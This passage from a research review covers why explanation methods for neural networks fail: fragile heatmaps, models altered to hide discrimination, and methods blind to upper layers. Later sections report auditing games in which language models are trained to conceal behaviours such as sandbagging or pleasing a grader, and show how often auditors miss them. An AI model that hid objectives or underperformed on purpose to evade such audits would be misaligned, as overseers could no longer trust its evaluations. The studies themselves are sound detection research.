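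A single unit can't reproduce the actual attack, however, because the relative change in the gradient is the same for every feature. The ranking of the features therefore stays the same, and so does a heatmap rescaled to a fixed total. The perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most. In a larger network, the gradient is a weighted mixture of many units' weight lists. An attacker can strengthen some units and weaken others, which changes the mixture and therefore the ranking.

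Ghorbani and colleagues show that, in a two-layer network, the input direction that most affects the explanation can differ from the one that most affects the prediction. They also measure the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe the two kinds of fragility as potentially orthogonal, though two random directions among 3,072 inputs would also be nearly orthogonal. The attack depends on the network having enough inputs for an attacker to change the explanation without changing the prediction.

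The Hessian formula applies to the smoothed copy of a ReLU network. The original network's score is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the boundaries. To change the gradient, the attacker has to push the input across a boundary, which is easy if boundaries are close together.

### A bound on how far a gradient map can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same cause geometrically. Their attack keeps the score almost constant, so the original and altered images lie on or very near the same level surface, the set of all inputs with the same score, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can change direction along the surface only if the surface bends.

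The principal curvatures measure how sharply the surface bends at each point. There is one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions, including those in which the surface bends most and least. On a sphere of radius R, they all equal 1/R. The bound also depends on the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path along the surface between two points. Two points on opposite sides of a narrow fold can be very close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

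Let n(p) be the gradient at point p, rescaled to length 1. For a network that uses a smooth version of the ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × D(p, p₀) ≤ βC × D(p, p₀)

Here λ is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, D is the geodesic distance, and C depends on the network's weights. The smoothness parameter β comes from the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which replaces the ReLU. As β grows, the softplus changes from a gentle curve to nearly the sharp corner of a ReLU. The proof bounds the Hessian by β times a product of weights, divides by the length of the gradient to bound the curvature, and adds up how much the gradient turns along the path.

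In the earlier model, whose score is the larger of two features, the level surface for a score of 1.00 has a right-angled corner at (1.00, 1.00). Along this surface from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), a path of length 0.02, the gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a difference of about 1.41. If the corner were slightly rounded, the bound would require a curvature of at least 1.41/0.02, or about 70, somewhere on the path, which is the curvature of a circle with a radius of about 0.014.

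The bound requires that the gradient's length stay above some fixed minimum in the neighbourhood, and that the nearby part of the level surface be in one piece. C grows as that minimum shrinks, so the bound is of little use where the score has levelled off. C also includes the product of the weights of many layers, so in a deep network it may be large enough for the bound to exceed 2, the greatest possible difference between two vectors of length 1. For an actual ReLU network, β is infinite, so the bound sets no limit.

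The result is therefore a poor predictor of how far a particular heatmap will move. It is more useful for showing that a smaller β would limit an attacker, and defences that smooth the explanation are based on it. It covers only the rescaled gradient map. Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar for methods such as LRP because their attacks succeeded on those too, but they have not proved it.

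The curvature argument holds the model fixed, so it explains only input fragility. Explanations can also be unstable because of sampling, which Sarpong and Commey identify as the cause in LIME and KernelSHAP, and which can affect explanations of even a model with no curvature.

### Freedom outside the data and manipulated models

Anders and colleagues illustrate the cause of manipulation with a bank that discriminates by gender. Gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and income runs from just above 0 to 1. The bank's model calculates a score by adding 0.9 times gender to 0.1 times income. If the bank approves scores above zero, it lends to every man, since men score at least 0.9, and refuses every woman, since women score at most −0.8.

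The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant,

0 × gender + 0.4 × income − 1 × tax = 0

The bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing anyone's result. Anders and colleagues add it 1,000 times.

| | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added weights | 0 | 400 | −1,000 |
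| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Share of the original gradient explanation | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of the altered gradient explanation | 0.06% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

A woman has an income of 0.5 and has paid 0.2 in tax. Her original score is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, and her altered score is −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85. The bank refuses her for the same reason as before, but the explanation now attributes the decision almost entirely to money.

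Gradient times input is just as misleading. In her case, gender's share of the total falls from about 95% to 0.2%. The contributions of income and tax are very large but nearly cancel, leaving 0.05. Someone who knew that tax depends on income could add the two and see that gender still determines the outcome. A chart showing only the size of each contribution would hide the cancellation.

Anders and colleagues proved the general theorem, which applies to curved regions and models of any shape. For any model and any target explanation, there is another model that gives exactly the same output as the first on the whole data manifold, and whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. Here D is the number of inputs, and d is the dimension of the data manifold, meaning the number of independent ways in which real data vary.

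The proof uses coordinates that run along the manifold in d directions and away from it in the other D − d. Matching the original model's outputs on the manifold fixes the slopes in the first d directions, but the manipulator can set the other slopes to exactly the target values. After rescaling, every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the squared error in each of the d fixed directions is at most 1. The mean squared error over all D directions is therefore at most d/D.

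For images of handwritten digits, D is 784, and Anders and colleagues chose 30 as a working estimate of d, so the limit on the error is about 0.04. Whether that limit is tight depends on the target. If 3% of the target's pixels score 0.5 and the rest score 0, even a blank heatmap would have an error below 0.01. In such cases the proof is more informative than the limit, because it shows that all of the error lies in d directions.

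The theorem assumes that real data lie exactly on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are inputs. This assumption is common in machine learning, but real data are noisy, and in the loan example a small deviation can change the decision. If a small deduction lowers the woman's tax from 0.2 to 0.199, her original score stays at −0.85, but her altered score rises to 0.15 and she gets the loan. The bank could reduce this risk by adding 10 times the expression instead of 1,000 times. The same deduction would then change her score by only 0.01, and gender would still make up only 6% of the gradient explanation.

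Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. It uses invented applicants because the licences for the two real credit datasets they first tried did not allow them to publish the results. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training will find it. Their experiments with heatmaps in the shape of a 42 are evidence that training can come close to such a function.

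The proof covers gradient maps, gradient times input and ε-LRP, but not integrated gradients, which the experiments also manipulated successfully. The classifiers that hid their use of race from LIME and SHAP relied on the same freedom, but at points further from the data, where those methods query the model. The theorem does not apply when a company leaves the model unchanged and supplies a different explanation.

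Ordinary training also leaves the network's slopes undetermined in directions that lead off the data manifold, so Anders and colleagues regard these slopes as essentially random. Part of a gradient map may therefore be unrelated to how the network treats real inputs, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Insensitivity to a network's weights comes from the explanation method. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed guided backpropagation on a small network with random weights. The network slides many small filters over the image, applies a ReLU to each result and combines the results into class scores.

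For a given patch of the image, a filter's ReLU is on only if the filter points at least partly in the same direction as the patch. The filters that are on have little else in common, so averaging them cancels their other components and leaves a vector proportional to the patch. The true gradient weights these filters by random numbers from the layer above. Because half of those numbers are negative, the patch cancels out as well and the map is pure noise.

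Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the remaining positive ones no longer cancel and each patch reappears. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters the whole map approximates the input image, whichever class the user asks about. Roughly 1,000 colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

Small filters are essential because a filter that covers the whole image has far more components to average out. Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to every pixel of a 64 by 64 image, and 70,000 of these units produced a worse picture than 64 small filters.

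The argument for trained networks is weaker. Trained filters respond to patterns such as edges, so patches without these patterns drop out of the map, which then shows only part of the image. To explain why the map hardly depends on the class, Nie and colleagues assume that all units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have nearly the same modified gradient. They support this by noting that two of these units have similar distributions of weights. But two units can have the same distribution even if their large weights are on quite different inputs.

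Their experiments partly make up for this weakness. In one, they kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers up to the start of the fifth block and randomised everything above. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. In another, they altered a photograph of a panda so that the network misclassified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map did not.

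### Why some versions of LRP forget the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in methods that pass back only positive contributions, including one common version of LRP. Each unit divides its relevance among the units in the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions, so each step down multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

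For example, suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The table shows the relevance at each layer for two classes, one whose relevance all starts at the first unit and one whose relevance all starts at the second.

| Layers passed | Class A, relevance of the two units | Class B, relevance of the two units |
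|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 6 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.571, 0.429 |

After six layers, the explanations of the two classes are practically the same. Each step mixes the relevance without subtracting any, so vectors that start out different become more alike. Matrices with negative entries don't always have this effect. A rotation, for example, keeps the angle between two vectors the same no matter how many times it is applied.

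Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying any vector by such a matrix gives a result along the same line, so results differ only in length or sign. Because heatmaps are normally rescaled before display, the upper layers then have almost no influence on them, even though those layers determine the predicted class.

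The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but in simulations with layers of VGG-16's sizes, seven matrices were enough for convergence to within the computer's precision. The theorem does not cover cases where the limiting matrix has a zero column or two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions, but convolutional layers with 1-by-1 filters do not, because they never mix different places in the image, so convergence happens separately at each place. With overlapping filters, convergence happens across the image, but more slowly.

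Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and passing these down through the layers below. With most of the modified methods, two different random starts produced relevance vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. With one version of LRP on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

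Some methods that work backwards through the network avoid the problem, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the version of LRP that amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT also avoids it, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

They also corrected part of the evidence from the original randomisation tests. A bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so the report that these maps do not change even when every weight is random is unreliable. Guided backpropagation still failed the corrected test, because its map stayed the same after the last layer was randomised. The failure is best described as insensitivity to the upper layers.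 This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the map shows the whole image for a random network but only parts of it for a trained one.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a rival account, in which these maps represent the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. It also objects that earlier theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new, but the DeepLIFT result is a counterexample. Still, the rival account may help to explain why such maps have been useful for finding spurious correlations, which would be surprising if the maps only copied the image.

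Sixt and colleagues accept that the fault may be harmless in some uses. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, small local features may be enough to predict the diagnosis, and the scans contain no competing object. But a method that ignores the upper layers is still vulnerable to the other failures, since input attacks and model manipulation have both succeeded against a positive-only version of LRP.

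### Attributions that fit opposite models

An attribution can depend on all the right weights and still not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

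The simplest case has one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness alone then makes the attribution equal to the change in output, f(1) − f(0). Compare three models, all with an output of 0 at the baseline:

- Model A rises steadily from 0 to 1. Its attribution is 1, and raising the feature further raises the score.
- Model B rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Its attribution is also 1, but raising the feature lowers the score.
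- Model C rises to 1 at the halfway point and then falls to 0. Its attribution is 0, but the score is still sensitive to the feature.

A loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher value would help can't tell A from B. The mistake in C also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome.

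The theorem extends this to networks with many features. A user who sees only the attribution must decide, for example, whether the score rises or falls with a feature near x. Bilodeau and colleagues add the worst-case probability of a correct answer for models whose score rises to the worst-case probability for models whose score falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

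The theorem requires a baseline some distance from x and a class of models flexible enough to vary between the two. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and these attributions give the right answer for them. The plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes to the input. The theorem covers the worst case, so a particular trained network may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in tests on eight datasets.

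*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that a linear summary obviously can't capture a highly non-linear model. This criticism is partly fair, since the general theorem needs flexible models. But Model B has only two straight pieces, so an attribution can mislead even when the model is fairly simple. The paper's own impossibility result concerns very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring features in groups.

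This problem can occur without any of the three failures. The input and the model stay the same, nobody is dishonest, and the attribution depends on the weights. The problem is a limit on faithfulness, or at least on what a user can infer from a faithful calculation. Sarpong and Commey propose that attribution failures in general arise when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That describes this problem well but fits manipulation less well, because a developer who manipulates a model deliberately builds it to mislead people who ask a reasonable question.

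A converse of the theorem is that any two different attributions can come from models that behave identically near x. A developer could therefore manipulate an applicant's attribution without changing the model's behaviour around that applicant, by altering the model closer to the baseline, where there may be no real applicants.

### Stand-in networks for language models

Similar questions arise for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) groups them with transcoders as "interpretable replacement networks". A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's internal computations from that computation's input. People read the features of both kinds of network and treat them as features of the model.

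Ladner and Althoff reworded sentences and compared the stand-in's 20 most active features before and after. For a minor change, they replaced one word with a synonym, and for a major change, they had a language model rephrase the sentence. The score is the share of features on either list that appear on both, averaged over the model's layers.

| Model | Stand-in | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
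| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

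A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 that about 5 did. Ladner and Althoff's statement that almost all dominant features change after a major rewording is true of the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, but with Gemma 2's autoencoder, about 14 of the 20 stayed on average. A feature also counts as lost in this score if another with nearly the same meaning replaces it.

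But the change can matter. In one example, the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen indicated the biological meaning of "culture". After a synonym replacement, they indicated workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

This resembles input fragility, except that the prediction sometimes changes too. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the minor rewordings, and in those cases a faithful stand-in might need to show different features. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and say that only a robust model should be expected to keep its features.

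They therefore also measured how closely the stand-in matches the model across a whole set of possible inputs. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on that set if, for every input in it, each number in the stand-in's output is within δ of the number it should reproduce. Here δ limits the output error, not a change to the input. The smallest valid δ is too hard to compute exactly, so they found a lower bound by searching for inputs with large errors and an upper bound with a formal verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output.

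For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so cautious proofs don't fully explain the growing mismatch. Standard training rewards a stand-in for matching the model on ordinary text, which leaves the stand-in less constrained on unusual wording. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to match the model across the whole set of rewordings, the proven limit on the mismatch fell by about 90%. Even then, they could prove survival under every rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own fragility.

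These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built the set for each layer from sampled activations, because current verifiers can't follow every possible rewording through the whole model. At layer 6, the sets they verified were about five times too small to connect with the sets for neighbouring layers.

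## Tests in which the right answer is known

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew what the network relied on, so a heatmap that changed might have been right or wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to rely on something they have chosen, confirming that it does, and checking whether an explanation shows it. Slack and colleagues built classifiers with a known bias, but they did so to defeat LIME and SHAP. Other researchers have planted faults to test how useful explanations are when nobody is trying to mislead the user.

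### Planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested attribution methods on four kinds of bug in image classifiers.

| Bug | How they planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | A mislabelled picture's heatmap looked much the same as with the right label |
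| Lost weights | Reset a trained network's weights, as in the randomisation tests | Guided backpropagation and several related methods again hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave networks pictures unlike those they had learned from | The heatmaps looked normal, though for most methods the ranking of pixels was unrelated to the normal one |

The network trained on the misleading backgrounds classified empty pictures of sky and bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the background. The ideal heatmap would therefore give all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Of 15 methods, 13 produced heatmaps with a structural similarity to this ideal of between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. On a looser target, which allowed for how each method scored the background by itself, the same two variants scored highest. Most methods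 exposed this bug, but their ranking depends on the measure.

For the mislabelled pictures, the heatmaps with right and wrong labels had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so a user could not have picked out the errors. Influence functions did better in a small extra test, where a user would have had to check about 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled picture.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. They rejected a model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but because of its wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps.

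The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its predictions were probably mostly right and the heatmap was the main clue to the flaw. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but they did not clearly reject the model. Those who saw integrated gradients rated it 3.05 on average, slightly higher than the 2.81 they gave a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions when they know the subject less well than they know dogs.

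### Cues that the user does not suspect

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew to look at the background, but an engineer at a hospital might not know what a faulty model had picked up. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

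Each cue appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To test whether a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of those images then switched to the class linked to the cue, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

The table lists the structural similarity scores for the tag. The "tag-only heatmap" assigns all the importance to the tag, which is correct for the faulty model and wrong for the sound one.

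| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: faulty model and tag-only heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: sound model and tag-only heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands: faulty and sound models, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs: faulty model and tag-only heatmap | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
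| Dogs: sound model and tag-only heatmap | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs: faulty and sound models, no tag in the image | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the gradient map matched the tag-only heatmap better in the sound model than in the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Guided backpropagation had the best detection score and the worst false-alarm score in all three tasks, as expected from a method that tends to reproduce the image.

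When the images contained no tag, guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for the faulty and sound models. The other methods had similarity scores of 0.42 or less, which is roughly what Adebayo and colleagues count as weak. They still conclude that these methods would not alert a user to an unknown cue. The scores alone do not establish this, but the conclusion is reasonable because a user rarely has a sound version of the model for comparison, and a heatmap of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag.

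All four methods were poor at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. It also works only if the user thinks to test for the right concept.

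In the same study, 200 people said whether they would recommend a model, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Some received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty model.

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The explanations had some effect on the others, who rated it 3, a point lower than with predictions alone. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and unwarned people who saw influence functions also gave the sound model a 3.

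*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation method on this task.

### Misleading explanations and trust

People in these studies often gave explanations too little weight, but people can also give them too much. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with law students who knew something about bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. All of the students said it should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

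Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two preferred facts. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show some of the 41 students exactly how it worked. They showed each of the others one of three explanations, each a different set of rules that agreed with the model on at least 97% of test cases. All the students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

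| What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the preferred facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Explanations that left out race and gender led most students to trust a model that almost nobody trusted after seeing its real rules. These explanations could still match the model because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

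The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% is probably one person out of 11. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is less likely to be. In a promising but very small follow-up, six students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

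Researchers now run similar tests, often called auditing games, on language models. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to please the automated grader used in its training. Three of the four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery*. However, four teams examining one model can't establish how often audits succeed.

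Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

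| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

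The three best tools needed only the ability to send text to the model. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools that used the model's internals had mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

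Sparse autoencoders helped in some individual cases. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

In another case, the agent, like the people who saw dog heatmaps, failed to act on relevant evidence. The model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases, and the sparse autoencoder's active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent still went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

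All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates do not show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, or hiding one's abilities in a test. A team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were built to underperform without being noticed, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A separate team of three or four had to identify the underperformers.

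The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read test transcripts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also flagged harmless models because of their odd habits. Further training was the most useful tool. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't provide reliable detection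 rates, but it shows that auditors can fail badly even with access to a model's internals.

### Whether planted faults resemble other faults

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can measure how often a given auditor finds it with a given tool. The result may not apply even to the same fault planted in another way. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

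An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average was 16.3% when a second model learned the quirk from the first model's outputs, and 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Real faults are more likely to arise during ordinary training, so many published tests may be too easy. But these models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

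Planting a fault can also make a test too hard by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the same models with the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into likely output words. The planted quirk was easier to see in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This correlation doesn't prove that the damage hid the quirk, because the training method might affect both the damage and the quirk's visibility.

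Researchers can also test explanations of faults that nobody planted, if an experiment can reveal the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

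They then gave another AI model the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language did not improve its predictions. All three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it often appears in the activations as a topic absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For the tool that uses ordinary language, the connection was explicit in only 0.6% of the relevant cases.

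This explanation is plausible, but predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown behaviour, so the comparison with planted behaviours is inexact. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a tool's success rate on planted faults will hold for natural ones.

Faults hidden by a capable adversary are harder to study. Taylor and colleagues' underperforming models are a reasonable stand-in for a dishonest developer's work. A model that chose when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal this, or harder, because it could adapt to the audit. Researchers can measure detection only for faults they know about, so a fault that an adversary had successfully hidden would not count as a miss in any of these rates.

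## Audits, legal duties to explain and deployed systems

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what a correct explanation should show, but a bank or hospital has no such answer to check against. Different methods also often explain the same prediction differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their day-to-day work.

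### Conflicting explanations

Explanation methods can conflict widely even on simple data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then explained one person's prediction with four methods. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while a method based on DiCE counterfactuals ranked capital gains first.

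A SHAP explanation and a counterfactual may both be right when they differ, because they describe different things. A feature can matter a lot in one and little in the other, even when the model is sound and nobody has tampered with it.

Each of the three failures can also make explanation methods disagree. Near a sharp bend in the score function, a gradient map may change while integrated gradients stays fairly steady. If a developer has altered a network to mislead Grad-CAM, the change may not mislead LRP, as Heo and colleagues found with ResNet50. Guided backpropagation may draw a bird's outline whatever the upper layers have learned, and so conflict with a gradient map that depends on them. Someone who sees only the disagreement can't tell which failure caused it.

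Agreement between explanation methods is not much more informative than disagreement. One of the networks that Heo and colleagues altered to mislead LRP also misled Grad-CAM. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could make a company's reports less confusing, but methods can agree on a wrong answer, and a developer who can train for agreement can produce it whether or not the explanations are faithful.

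The usual tests for fragility and insensitivity can narrow down why an explanation fails, but neither identifies a manipulated model. To do that, an auditor has to compare the explanations with the model's decisions about real people.

### When the explainer has opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, as does a company helping doctors detect skin cancer. But a bank that has refused a loan does not want to give the applicant grounds for a complaint. They argue that post-hoc explanations cannot do what lawmakers want from them in adversarial settings like the bank's.

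Lawmakers ask for explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. Many explanations are defensible, and the company using the model can pick one that suits it. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, within limits, the model itself, and none of these choices looks like cheating.

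Their experiments show how much room this leaves:

- On the German Credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- For a typical applicant in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another with similar accuracy.
- On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases. Their SHAP explanations could still differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed.
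- On breast cancer data, it was hard to distinguish the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of one trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy.

The breast cancer result is a small-scale version of the shuffled-label test, with the comparison made by eye. The other results don't depend on a fault in the explanation method. Two models that make the same prediction for different reasons should have different explanations, so a company benefits from being able to choose between them.

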